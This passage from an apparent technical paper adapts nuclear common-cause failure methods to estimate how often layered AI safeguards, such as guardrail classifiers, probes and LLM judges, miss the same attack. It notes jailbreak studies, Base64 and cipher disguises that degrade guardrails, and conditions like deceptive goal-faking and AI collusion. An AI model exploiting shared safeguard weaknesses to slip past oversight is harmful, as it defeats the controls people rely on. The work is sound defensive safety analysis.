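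Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge a weakness in the shock model and credit Toeda, a critic, with pointing it out. The correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. The same 10% miss rate and 0.44 correlation fit a model with no shocks, in which each fault has its own difficulty and reviewers miss it independently. Under both models, two reviewers miss the same fault 4.9% of the time. With nine reviewers, all nine miss it 4.6% of the time under the shock model and 0.9% under the difficulty model.

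We can use Kohli's data to choose between them, because he reports how often all nine judges were wrong and how often none was. The table shows each model fitted to the average error rate of 32.5% and the correlation of 0.391 in his data. The difficulty model draws each item's error probability from a Beta distribution, the two-category version of a Dirichlet.

| Items out of 1,000 | All nine wrong | None wrong |
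|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | fewer than 1 | 29 |
| Common shock | 158 | 116 |
| Varying difficulty | 47 | 288 |
| Observed | 51 | 290 |

The difficulty model fits closely, while the shock model overstates total failure threefold. This is compatible with Kohli's conclusion that difficulty explains only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, because he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. In the model, a difficult item is one that tends to mislead all the judges, which shared training data could cause.

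The counts also provide an alpha-factor measured directly on AI models. At least one judge was wrong on 710 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so α_9 is 7.2%.

### From a beta factor to a prior bound

An analyst who wants to use a beta factor as a prior bound has to convert it to an alpha-factor. The beta-factor model's conversion for three safeguards extends to a group of any size k:

α_k = β / [β + k(1 − β)] = β / [k − (k − 1)β]

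For three safeguards, a beta factor of 0.46 gives an upper limit of 0.46 / 2.08, or 0.22. The top of the IEC 61508 range, 0.05, gives 0.05 / 2.9, or 0.017. A company that takes its upper limit from electronics therefore starts with one thirteen times lower than a company that takes it from language models, and claims before running any tests that fewer than 1.7% of its failures are joint.

The 22% is a reasonable upper limit for α_3, but it can be much too low for the joint-failure fraction, which also includes double failures. If each safeguard misses a share p of demands, two given safeguards both miss P_both and all three miss P_all, then

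- at least one safeguard misses 3p − 3P_both + P_all of demands
- exactly two miss 3(P_both − P_all).

With Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures, p is 10% and P_both is 4.94%. P_all is 4.65% in the shock model and 3.20% in the difficulty model.

| Three safeguards, same pairwise data | α_2 | α_3 | Joint-failure fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta factor of 0.46, no coincidences | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| Common shock plus coincidences | 4% | 23% | 28% |
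| Varying difficulty | 28% | 17% | 46% |

The difficulty model fits the judges much better, so 46% is the joint-failure fraction to borrow from them. This figure depends little on the assumed miss rate. With a miss rate of 1% instead of 10% and the same correlation, about 40% of failure events are still joint under the difficulty model. It is unknown whether the correlation would stay the same at such a low miss rate, although it did not fall on the task where Kohli's judges made far fewer errors.

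### What is known about safety classifiers

None of these experiments tested safeguards. People disagreed strongly on a third of Kohli's items, so some of the judges' errors were arguable. The judges also made mistakes in every direction, whereas this method counts only a safeguard's misses as failures. Programming problems have exact answers, but it is often unclear whether something counts as "harmful". No one in these studies chose inputs to defeat the models.

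Yang's experiment with judges of agents' actions is closer. His two judges had a beta factor of about 46%, almost the same as Ghanem and Al-Bander's figure. The agreement is partly luck, since it rests on one pair. Yang's rule layer and judge missed slightly fewer actions together than they would have if their misses were independent, so a limit based on language models would be far too high for that pair.

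Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had six language models judge whether online comments were toxic. A simple majority vote was right 69% of the time, and a vote that gave better judges more weight was right 72%. A method that also modelled the dependence between judges' votes reached 79%. The dependence was therefore large enough to matter on a task that real safeguards perform, but the gain in accuracy doesn't measure how many toxic comments several judges missed together.

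The best match to the problem is *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). One experiment attacked each defence separately and compared which harmful behaviours the attacks could produce. The most correlated pair, at 0.646, was two probes (classifiers that read a model's internal activity) attached to the same network and trained on the same data. But two repeat runs against the undefended model had a correlation of 0.620, so most of the overlap probably arose because some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, whatever the defence.

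A company can't remove that kind of overlap by buying a different probe, and it counts fully towards the joint-failure fraction. But the correlation of 0.646 between vulnerable behaviours doesn't measure the rate of joint misses, because the attacker could use a different prompt against each defence. A second experiment in the paper runs every defence on the final prompts from the attacks on all the others. This produces real joint failures, and companies could test their own safeguards the same way.

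Reports on guardrail models, which are classifiers that block unsafe content, may give results only for each model separately. *TRACE* (2026), for example, lists miss rates and false-alarm rates for 18 guardrails. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts. If a second guardrail had the same miss rate, the two could miss exactly the same prompts or have no misses in common.

The benchmark results show signs of a shared weakness. When attackers disguised their requests with ciphers or encodings such as Base64, PolyGuard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B both did badly at judging the reasoning a model wrote in reply. Their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms and reach 100% for a perfect classifier, fell to 15% and 39%. Item-by-item results would show how many of those errors coincided. Anyone who has run several guardrails on the same prompts could publish these results with almost no extra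 work.

### Arguments about shared failure modes

When nobody has measured joint failures, an analyst can at least ask which conditions would defeat several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai check seven techniques for training AI systems to behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include sudden jumps in AI capability, models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and collusion between separate AI systems.

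Three of the techniques train a model on feedback or labels from people, another AI model, or a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that these three share five of the seven weaknesses. One weakness, dangerous generalisation from training to new situations, affects six of the seven techniques. Some pairs share far fewer weaknesses. For example, debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, shares only that one clear weakness with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

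Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and give no rates. A shared weakness means two techniques can fail under the same condition, but the joint-failure fraction also depends on how often the condition arises and how often each technique then fails. The techniques are also ways of building a model, so they don't act on individual demands as a classifier does. An analysis like this can give a company good reason to reject a low upper limit, but the company can't use it to set the limit.

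### Choosing limits a company can defend

If all three safeguards are language models, a company could defend an upper prior limit of about one half for the joint-failure fraction. It should keep the lower prior limit at zero, because evidence that AI models often share errors doesn't prove that a particular group must. If the group combines a language model with fixed rules or human reviewers, there is too little evidence from similar systems to justify narrower limits, so near-ignorance limits are safer.

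An upper prior limit of about one half improves little on near-ignorance. For the company with twenty single failures and s = 2, a limit of 46% reduces the upper bound from 9.1% to 4.2%. The company could reach the same 4.2% without borrowing a prior limit if its next 26 failure events were also single. Running more attacks may well be easier than persuading a sceptical regulator that results from judging sentences apply to the company's classifiers, and any joint failure the attacks revealed would be worth knowing about.

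## A worked example with three AI models and no joint failure

*More Agents, More Reliable?*, by Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), gives failure counts for three AI models that did the same task side by side and never failed together. The researchers wanted to know whether a majority vote among the three would be more reliable than the best model alone. They did not estimate alpha-factors, so the bounds below are a new calculation from their counts. The models read documents and do not guard anything, so they are only a stand-in for safeguards, but a fairly good one, because every failure in the group analysed here was a missing hazard warning, much like a classifier failing to raise an alarm.

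### Reading hazard pages

For each regulated substance, the European Chemicals Agency publishes a page listing the hazard statements, which are standard warnings such as "highly flammable liquid and vapour". Each model received images of a saved page and had to return the statements on it. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the agency's list exactly. The vote's answer consisted of every statement that at least two of the three models reported.

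Tunctürk and colleagues chose nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, and gave each page to each model ten times. Of the 270 calls, they excluded three to Gemini-2.5-Flash that ended in server errors. No model failed on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven substances have several statements each, and there the results differed widely:

| Model | Runs failed | Substances affected | What went wrong |
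|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0 of 7 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 1 of 7 | Returned no statements at all |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 3 of 7 | Left out one statement |

Gemini's failures and Qwen's fell on different substances, so no run had two wrong answers.

To estimate how reliable the vote is, Tunctürk and colleagues first used a set of priors to put a range on each model's failure probability. They followed *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which developed the method for one model at a time and left dependence in agent workflows to later work. They then combined the three ranges in a network to calculate how often at least two models fail on the same page.

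The combination needs a value for γ, the share of the best model's failure probability that comes from a cause defeating all three models at once. Tunctürk and colleagues assume values from 0 to 1 and leave estimating γ to future work. The best model, GPT-5-mini, hardly ever fails, so even γ = 1 adds little. If the voting step itself never fails, raising γ from 0 to 1 moves the upper end of the vote's estimated failure rate from 6.1% to 7.1%. Two wrong answers are enough to spoil a vote, but γ excludes weaknesses that only Gemini and Qwen share, which the alpha-factor α_2 would include.

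### The same results counted three ways

If each run of a page is one demand, the seven substances give 70 demands and 37 failure events. The counts of single, double and triple failures are (37, 0, 0). With near-ignorance priors and s = 2, the joint-failure fraction is between 0 and 2/39 (5.1%).

If each substance counts as one demand, there are only four failure events, one from Gemini and three from Qwen. The counts are (4, 0, 0) and the upper bound is 2/6, or 33%.

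One of the three lost Gemini calls was in a run on acetone where Qwen left out a statement. With Gemini missing, the two remaining models had to agree on each statement, so the vote left out that statement too, which was its only wrong answer in the study. Tunctürk and colleagues treat the lost call as missing data, which makes sense if the aim is to measure how well Gemini reads. For a group of safeguards, whether a lost call counts as a failure depends on what the system does when one of them doesn't respond. If a classifier times out and the request goes ahead anyway, the timeout counts as a miss.

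| How to count | Single, double, triple | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 37, 0, 0 | 0% | 5.1% |
| Runs, with a lost call as a failure | 36, 1, 0 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Substances | 4, 0, 0 | 0% | 33% |
| Substances, with a lost call as a failure | 3, 1, 0 | 17% | 50% |

The second row covers only the seven substances. Gemini's other two lost calls were on the single-statement pages, where nothing else went wrong. Adding them as single failures changes the bounds to 2.4% and 7.3%. In the last row, a substance counts as failed if at least one run failed.

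Whether the lower bound is zero therefore depends on a rule about lost calls. The choice between runs and substances matters more because it changes the upper bound by a factor of more than six.

### Why ten runs are not ten demands

Qwen failed all ten runs on each of three substances' pages, which gave 30 failures. The nine repeat runs of each page gave no further information about how Qwen would do on a new page. Gemini was less predictable and failed seven of its ten runs on one page, but those seven failures still concern a single page.

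Treating the runs as independent can also produce a false discovery. If Gemini's 7 failures and Qwen's had fallen at random among the 69 runs with three valid answers, both models would have been wrong in about three runs. The chance of no overlap would have been about 1.7%, so an analyst might conclude that the two models make up for each other's weaknesses. But Gemini's failures were all on one of the seven substances, and Qwen's were on three. As Tunctürk and colleagues point out, the chance that Gemini's substance would not be among Qwen's three is 4/7, or 57%. The lack of overlap is therefore only weak evidence that the models compensate for each other.

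The paper gives the effective size of its whole test as between 9 and 267 observations. When the analysis was repeated by substance, the upper end of the vote's estimated failure rate rose from 6.2% to 41%, and the results could no longer distinguish the vote from GPT-5-mini alone.

Larger studies have measured how much a repeated run is worth. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, asking ten times about each answer. On the half of their material with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgements of the same item was 0.50 to 0.93. Ten correlated judgements are worth

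10 / [1 + (10 − 1) × correlation]

independent ones, which comes to between 1.07 and 1.81. On those items, the formula never reaches two however many times one asks.

If the hazard pages behave similarly, the 37 failed runs count as about 4 to 7 independent failures, and the upper bound on the joint-failure fraction is between 23% and 34%, close to the result from counting substances. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting an effective sample size into a formula made for whole independent trials, as this adjustment does, is only a first approximation, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. Zhang and Martinez also sampled their models with more randomness than Gemini and Qwen had here, so the true correlation on the hazard pages may be higher.

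Whether repeated runs mislead depends on whether the claim is about new inputs or the ones tested. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. Similarly, the ten runs per page are good evidence about how these models handle these seven pages. A company with a fixed list of inputs could use repeated runs on that list, but nobody can list the attacks a safeguard will face.

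The 210 calls would have supported a much better bound if the researchers had run each model once on pages for 70 substances instead of ten times on pages for seven. If the same share of substances had caused a failure, there would have been 40 separate failure events and, with none of them joint, an upper bound of 4.8%. New pages cost more than new runs, since someone has to save each page and record the correct answer. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per problem is about 0.53 times the square root of the ratio between the cost of a new problem and the cost of a run. On their figures, ten runs per page would be best only if a new page cost about 350 times as much as a run. They recommend two or three runs per problem on part of the material to measure the correlation, and new problems after that.

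Safety reports have the same problem with the unit of counting. Kaur describes Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a bad response. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can use the card to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%, at 95% confidence), but not the share of responses that are harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A company that publishes alpha-factors should say which unit it used and how many times it ran each item.

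### Adding prior limits

An analyst who finds near-ignorance too cautious can cap the prior value of α_3, the fraction of failure events in which all three models fail. Two candidates for this cap, U, are 22%, taken from language models that judge text, and 1.7%, taken from a standard for safety electronics. With no triple failures on record, the upper bound on α_3 is s × U / (N + s), where N is the number of recorded failure events and s is the weight given to the prior.

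| Highest prior value of α_3 | s | Imagined triple failures (s × U) | Upper bound from 37 runs | Upper bound from 4 substances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (near-ignorance) | 2 | 2 | 5.1% | 33% |
| 22% | 10 | 2.2 | 4.7% | 16% |
| 1.7% | 10 | 0.17 | 0.36% | 1.2% |

If we count runs, the 22% limit makes almost no difference. It cuts the highest prior value to about a fifth, but the larger s that goes with it multiplies the weight of the prior by five, so the analyst adds about as many imagined triple failures as before. If we count substances, the limit halves the bound, but most of that improvement comes from the prior, which now has the weight of ten imagined events against four real ones.

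The 1.7% limit gives far lower bounds, but the test can't show which limit is right. If all three models failed together in 1.7% of failure events, there would be no triple failure among 37 independent events 53% of the time, or among four events 93% of the time. A company that reported 0.36% would mostly be reporting its belief that language models fail together as rarely as well-designed electronics, which the experiments with AI judges contradict.

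These limits apply only to α_3. The same judges' limit for the whole joint-failure fraction is 46%. With s = 2, that limit gives an upper bound on the fraction of 2.4% when counting runs and 15% when counting substances.

### Limits with a stated probability

The 5.1% is an upper expectation, so the true fraction can be higher. A regulator is more likely to want a limit that the fraction stays below with a stated probability.

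The 95% *credible limit* is simple to calculate if the analyst sorts failure events only into single and joint. Under near-ignorance with s = 2, the least favourable prior adds two imagined joint failures to the 37 real single ones. The joint-failure fraction then has a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 37. Its mean, the upper expectation, is 2/39, or 5.1%. The distribution puts 5% of its probability above 11.9%, so the credible limit is more than twice the upper expectation.

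Classical statistics needs no prior. It looks for the largest fraction p at which an unbroken run of 37 single failures would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^37 = 0.05

The solution is 7.8%. A common shortcut, the *rule of three*, divides three by the number of observations and gives 8.1%. Bernard shows that the classical limit equals the credible limit with s = 1, so 11.9% is higher than 7.8% because it includes one more imagined joint failure.

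| Joint-failure fraction, s = 2 where it applies | 37 runs | 4 substances |
|---|---|---|
| Upper expectation | 5.1% | 33% |
| Classical 95% limit | 7.8% | 53% |
| 95% credible limit | 11.9% | 66% |

The first column is valid only if the 37 runs are independent, and they clearly aren't. With the more defensible count, the results are consistent with half of all failures being joint.

Kaur argues that laboratories should publish limits of this kind whenever a safety test finds no harmful outputs, since they already have the numbers needed to calculate them. The same applies when a test finds no joint failures.

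### From a fraction to a rate

A company usually cares more about how often an attack gets past everything than about the share of failures that are joint. For three safeguards the conversion is

q_3 = [3α_3 / (α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3)] × q_t

Counting runs, the three models failed on 37 of 209 valid calls, so the average miss rate q_t is 17.7%. (The models are very unequal, but the rate at which all three fail depends only on their average.) The worst case within the near-ignorance bounds makes α_3 2/39, α_2 zero and α_1 37/39. The term in brackets is then 6/43, or 14%, and

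q_3 = 0.140 × 0.177 = 2.5%

This is a plug-in value, calculated by putting the mean of α_3 into the formula. Averaging the whole ratio over the posterior distribution, as Troffaes and colleagues do, gives 2.4%.

The alpha-factors were not really necessary here. All three models received the same 70 demands and never failed together, so an analyst can apply Walley's formula directly to that count, which gives an upper bound of 2/72, or 2.8%. The lost Gemini call doesn't affect this bound, because GPT-5-mini was right on all 70 runs and so all three models could not have failed on any of them.

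The alpha-factor route gives 2.5%, below the direct bound of 2.8%, only because it includes two imagined triple failures when estimating α_3 but not when estimating q_t. Including them in both adds six misses and six calls, which raises q_t to 43/215, or 20%, and q_3 to 2.8%. The inconsistency has a larger effect with less data. When we count substances, the plug-in value is 11% and the direct bound is 2/9, or 22%.

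The shortcut is legitimate when q_t comes from a separate, much larger record, because two imagined failures would then hardly change it. Suppose a company knows from 100,000 separate tests of each safeguard that the average miss rate is 1%. If it also has 37 independent failure events, all single, from tests of the whole group, the upper bound on q_3 is 14% of 1%, or 0.14%. To reach that bound directly, with s = 2, it would have to run about 1,430 demands through all three safeguards and see no triple failure.

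How much work the alpha-factors save depends on how the company found the 37 failure events. If each safeguard misses 1% of ordinary demands and no two miss the same one, about 3% of demands produce a failure event. Collecting 37 events then takes about 1,230 demands, each run through all three safeguards. Those demands already give a direct bound of 0.16%, so the alpha-factors add almost nothing. They save work if the company found its failure events with fewer demands, for example by using attacks so difficult that half of them defeat at least one safeguard, as happened with the hazard pages. The company must then assume that failures on difficult attacks are joint as often as failures on ordinary demands.

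So the alpha-factor route helps mainly when the single-failure rates come from a much larger data set than the joint tests, as they often do for nuclear plants. Where an AI company can run all its safeguards together automatically, direct testing is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. The largest of eight public test sets reviewed in the paper has 2,100 prompts. Kaur calculates that if none of them produced a harmful output, the harm rate would be below 0.14% at 95% confidence, assuming the prompts are independent. The alpha-factor route is more attractive for safeguards that are expensive to test together, such as human reviewers or monitors that need whole sessions.

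Direct counting by runs also makes the vote look misleadingly good. Two wrong answers can make the vote wrong, and multiplying Gemini's and Qwen's failure rates predicts that both will be wrong on 4.3% of runs. The direct upper bound is 2.8%, which would mean that the models fail together less often than independent models would. When we count substances instead of runs, the bound is 22% and the apparent advantage disappears.

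### How many failures would be enough

Suppose a company wants to show that at most 1% of its failure events are joint, and it sees no joint failures. With near-ignorance the upper expectation is s / (N + s), so it needs N = 99s failure events. The other standards need different numbers:

| What must be no more than 1% | Failure events needed, none of them joint |
|---|---|
| Upper expectation, s = 1 | 99 |
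| Upper expectation, s = 2 | 198 |
| Classical 95% limit | 299 |
| 95% credible limit, s = 2 | 472 |
| Upper expectation, s = 10 | 990 |

If one joint failure occurs, the upper expectation with s = 2 becomes 3 / (N + 2), and the company needs 298 failure events instead of 198 to reach its target. It should therefore fix its standard and stopping point in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to stop testing before another joint failure can occur, or to relax the standard after one does.

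These are independent failure events, and most demands don't produce one. On material as hard as the hazard pages, where four substances in seven caused a failure, collecting 198 events would take about 350 different substances, fifty times as many as the study had in that group. Better safeguards fail less often, so it takes more demands to learn what fraction of their failures they share. Safeguards that each miss 1% of demands would need at least 6,600 demands, and safeguards that each miss 0.1% would need at least 66,000.

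## When the safeguards are not alike

The alpha-factor model treats the safeguards in a group as exchangeable, so each one is equally likely to fail alone, and each pair is equally likely to fail without the others. Troffaes and colleagues assume this to keep the formulas simple. They note that it can't hold for components in different states of health, whose single failures occur at different rates. The assumption is even less plausible for a group made up of a list of text patterns, a language model and a human reviewer.

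When safeguards differ, an analyst can still count single and joint failures, and the joint-failure fraction correctly summarises the counts. The assumption that the safeguards are alike matters when the analyst applies that fraction to a particular safeguard or pair. For example, the formula for q_2 divides double failures equally among the pairs, even if one pair produced them all.

### How a weak safeguard lowers the fraction

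In the hazard-page study by Tunctürk and colleagues, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accounted for 30 of the 37 failed runs. With only GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash in the group, there would have been 7 failure events, none joint, and the upper bound on the joint-failure fraction with s = 2 would have been 2/9, or 22%. Adding Qwen lowers the bound to 5.1%, even though its failures provide no information about how the other two fail together. If we count substances instead of runs, adding Qwen lowers the bound from 67% to 33%.

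The effect can also hide a shared weakness that does appear in the data. Suppose that safeguards A and B each miss 2% of demands, including 1% that both miss. The company then adds a filter that misses half of all demands at random.

| | A and B | A, B and the crude filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard misses | 3% | 51.5% |
| Two or more miss | 1% | 2% |
| Joint-failure fraction | 33% | 3.9% |
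| A's misses that at least one other safeguard shares | 50% | 75% |
| All safeguards miss | 1% | 0.5% |

The filter halves the rate at which attacks get past every safeguard, but it cuts the joint-failure fraction more than eightfold. A company that reported only this fraction could therefore improve its figures by buying a bad filter. Converting the fraction to a component share (the share of an average safeguard's misses that are joint) gives 8.3%. An analyst who applied this share to A would conclude that A and at least one other safeguard miss 0.17% of demands together, when the true figure is 1.5%.

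### A separate fraction for each safeguard

The analyst can avoid this error by estimating, for each safeguard separately, how often at least one other failed when it did. Walley's formula still applies, but N is now the total number of times that safeguard failed.

| Model | Failed runs | Bounds on the share that another model shares | Upper bound if each substance counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
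| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 0 to 6.3% (2/32) | 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 | 0 to 22% (2/9) | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 to 100% | 100% |

All three models can fail together only when GPT-5-mini, the best of them, fails, so its share matters most, but the study provides no information about it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general rule for two models that check the same claims. The rate at which both accept a false claim can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. When the models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims, both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, and 5% if the less accurate model repeats every error of the more accurate one.

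Suppose a company knew from 100,000 separate tests that GPT-5-mini misses 0.1% of demands. The three models could then fail together on between 0% and 0.1% of demands. An analyst who multiplied the 0.1% by the previous section's pooled upper component share of 14% would report a limit of 0.014%. That sevenfold reduction would be based entirely on failures of Gemini and Qwen.

The problem remains when safeguards are compared in pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the probability that both models in a pair are wrong, given that at least one is, which is the joint-failure fraction for two. If one safeguard misses 1% of demands and the other misses those same demands plus another 19%, this measure is only 5%, even though the weaker safeguard catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

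To measure the best safeguard's share, a company can run that safeguard on a large set of attacks and then run the others on only the attacks it missed. This sample would distort the joint-failure fraction for the group, but it is the right one for the best safeguard's share. Eighteen misses, none of them shared, would lower the upper bound to 10%. If the best safeguard misses one attack in a thousand, finding eighteen misses takes about 18,000 attacks, but the other safeguards, which may be slow or expensive, have to process only those eighteen.

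### A category for every combination

A more complete fix gives each combination of failed safeguards its own category. Three safeguards need seven categories (A alone, B alone, C alone, three pairs and the triple), four need fifteen, and ten need 1,023.

With near-ignorance priors, the extra categories do not change the bounds for the group, as Walley intended. The seven-category model also reproduces the separate bounds of 2/32 and 2/9. However, it gives the same upper bound of 5.1% to all five combinations that never occurred in the hazard-page study, from GPT-5-mini failing alone to all three models failing. To get narrower bounds, the analyst has to justify prior limits for each combination, and few companies could do so for all seven.

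Troffaes and Blake (2013), in *A Robust Data Driven Approach to Quantifying Common-Cause Failure in Power Networks*, worked out the case of two unequal components. Their components are power circuits, which can fail together when a landslide brings down a tower that carries both. They give circuits A and B their own total failure rates, q_A and q_B, and keep a single rate q_2 for double failures. Counting individual failures, as in the derivation for identical components, gives

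q_2 = [α_2 / (α_1 + 2α_2)] × (q_A + q_B)

Subtracting q_2 from each circuit's total failure rate gives the rate at which it fails alone. In their introductory example, A fails 3 times a year, B fails 5 times, and 15% of failure events involve both circuits. The circuits then fail together 1.04 times a year, while A fails alone 1.96 times and B fails alone 3.96 times. With the average rate of 4, the symmetric formula gives the same q_2, but it puts the shared part of each circuit's failures at 26%, when it is 35% for A and 21% for B.

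Their main example concerns two circuits in north-east England. Over twelve years A failed 7 times and B failed 4 times, and 3 of these were double failures. Troffaes and Blake combine this record with a Dirichlet prior for the alpha-factors and a separate Gamma prior for each circuit's failure rate:

| Quantity | Prior value | Data | Weight of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failure events that are double | 18%, from a large group of circuits at the same voltage | 14 of 38, from 11 neighbouring circuits | 0 to 15 failure events |
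| Failures of A per year | 0.386, from its equipment and length | 7 in 12 years | 0 to 10 years |
| Failures of B per year | 0.328, from its equipment and length | 4 in 12 years | 0 to 10 years |

The posterior mean of α_2 lies between (14 + 15 × 0.18) / (38 + 15), or 31.5%, and 14/38, or 36.8%. The expected sum of the two failure rates lies between 0.824 and 0.917 a year. Troffaes and Blake combine these ranges and expect 0.194 to 0.245 double failures a year, or one every four or five years. The asymmetry matters because B was the more reliable circuit in the record, but three of its four failures coincided with a failure of A, compared with three of A's seven.

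The method still relies partly on exchangeability. Three double failures were too few to estimate α_2, so Troffaes and Blake also used the failure records of neighbouring circuits, which assumes that nearby circuits share their failures to the same extent. An AI company that took α_2 from another group of safeguards would make the same assumption.

Borrowing α_2 can even produce impossible results, because the priors treat α_2 and the failure rates as independent. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of demands, a rule layer misses 19%, and the company borrows an α_2 of 15%. The formula then gives a q_2, the share of demands that both miss, of 2.6%, which is more than the classifier misses in total. With these miss rates, α_2 can't be higher than 1/19, or 5.3%. An analyst should therefore check that q_2 never exceeds the lower of the two miss rates.

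Troffaes and Blake say that extending the mathematics to more components is quite easy, but that estimating so many kinds of joint failure would probably require keeping some symmetry. One compromise is to give each safeguard its own category for single failures and pool joint failures by the number of safeguards that fail. Four safeguards then need seven categories instead of fifteen, but pooling hides which pairs fail together.

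### Grouping safeguards by family or data source

A company could instead pool only safeguards that resemble one another, such as those that share a model family or a source of training data. Nuclear engineers do something similar with equipment. Ma, Zhang and colleagues recommend starting the estimates for each type of equipment from a separate prior.

Model family is a poor guide to which AI models make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on true and false claims, using probes that read each model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the correlation was also higher within families (0.42)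 than across them (0.35), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).

The reason is that joint errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models wrongly accept shares p_1 and p_2 of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p_1p_2 + ρ × √[p_1(1 − p_1) × p_2(1 − p_2)]

When both error rates are 10%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. A partner from another family that is also less accurate can easily cancel this gain. Joint error rates for individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a shared family is a poor guide to how often two safeguards fail together. Grouping safeguards by similar miss rates would be a better starting point, although it doesn't guarantee similar overlap either.

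Groups also overlap. A classifier may share its training data with one safeguard and its vendor with another, so no way of dividing the safeguards into separate groups keeps together every pair that shares something.

### Splitting failures by cause

O'Connor and Mosleh allow for overlapping groups by estimating a separate alpha-factor for each cause of failure. In their invented example, pump 1 shares a maintenance team and a room with pump 2, and an installation procedure with pump 3. They sort 175 pump failures by cause:

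| Cause | Share of failure events | Double failures among them | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment of the room | 50% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Maintenance | 35% | 3.0% | 1.05% |
| Installation procedure | 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

For any pair, the analyst adds the products for the causes the pair shares. This gives an α_2 of 3.9% for pumps 1 and 2, and 0.1% for pumps 1 and 3. Pooling the causes would give both pairs 4.0%. An AI company could apply the same approach to a language model and a rule layer that share a written policy but no training data, though it would have to add coincidences separately.

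American nuclear researchers developed this idea into the *causal alpha-factor method*, which sorts failures into five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. The method only partly solves the problem of unlike components. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, point out that it still assumes the same failure probability for every component. They also considered a network model that lets components differ. For each cause, this model needs the probability that the cause is present, that a component then fails, and that the cause spreads to other components. They rejected it as too complex, partly because existing records may not reveal some of these probabilities.

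The 2026 review by Wishart and colleagues found serious problems with the data behind the causal method. The database allows only one cause per failure, although most failures have a chain of causes. In one example, maintenance staff leave a pump's control cabinet badly sealed, a steam leak makes the room humid, and the pump fails. The recorded cause would usually be the humidity, which does little to help prevent the next failure. Analysts have also given different causes to the same failure in different records.

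Analysts can also distort the fractions by investigating some failures more thoroughly than others. Failures with an unknown cause include 2 joint events and about 438 single ones. Wishart and colleagues think this very low joint share probably reflects how analysts coded the events, perhaps because analysts spend more time investigating joint failures. A company that investigated every joint miss by its safeguards but few single ones would create the same pattern.

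Failures caused by extreme weather and similar stresses have an α_2 of 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should leave these failures out of the model and treat them as consequences of a specific event, such as debris blocking a water intake. By the same reasoning, a company whose safeguards all run on one cloud service should model an outage of that service directly.

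Splitting also leaves very little data in each category. About a quarter of the published causal estimates have an *error factor* (the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median) above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would exclude the estimates above 20 and ask experts instead. They also suggest assigning a failure to several causes by weight, for example half to wear and half to poor maintenance.

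Dividing the data by cause raises the near-ignorance upper bound. Twenty single failures give an upper bound of 9.1% on the joint-failure fraction. If they are split equally among five causes, each cause has four failures and an upper bound of 2/6, so the weighted average of the five bounds is 33%. The bound rises because each cause receives its own two imagined joint failures. The American method adjusts its causal estimates to add up to the ordinary ones, which prevents this inflation in the total but adds no information about any single cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues now prefer the estimates based on equipment type, even for the incident assessments that the causal method was meant to improve, and report no plans for further research on the causal method.

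### Mapping shared inputs

When there are too few failures to sort, a company can still trace which inputs its safeguards share. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a map for groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a database. The map links each possible upstream fault, such as an out-of-date data feed, to every reviewer it can reach. It is used to calculate the *structural cut*, the smallest number of faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and one faulty feed reaches three of them, the cut is 1.

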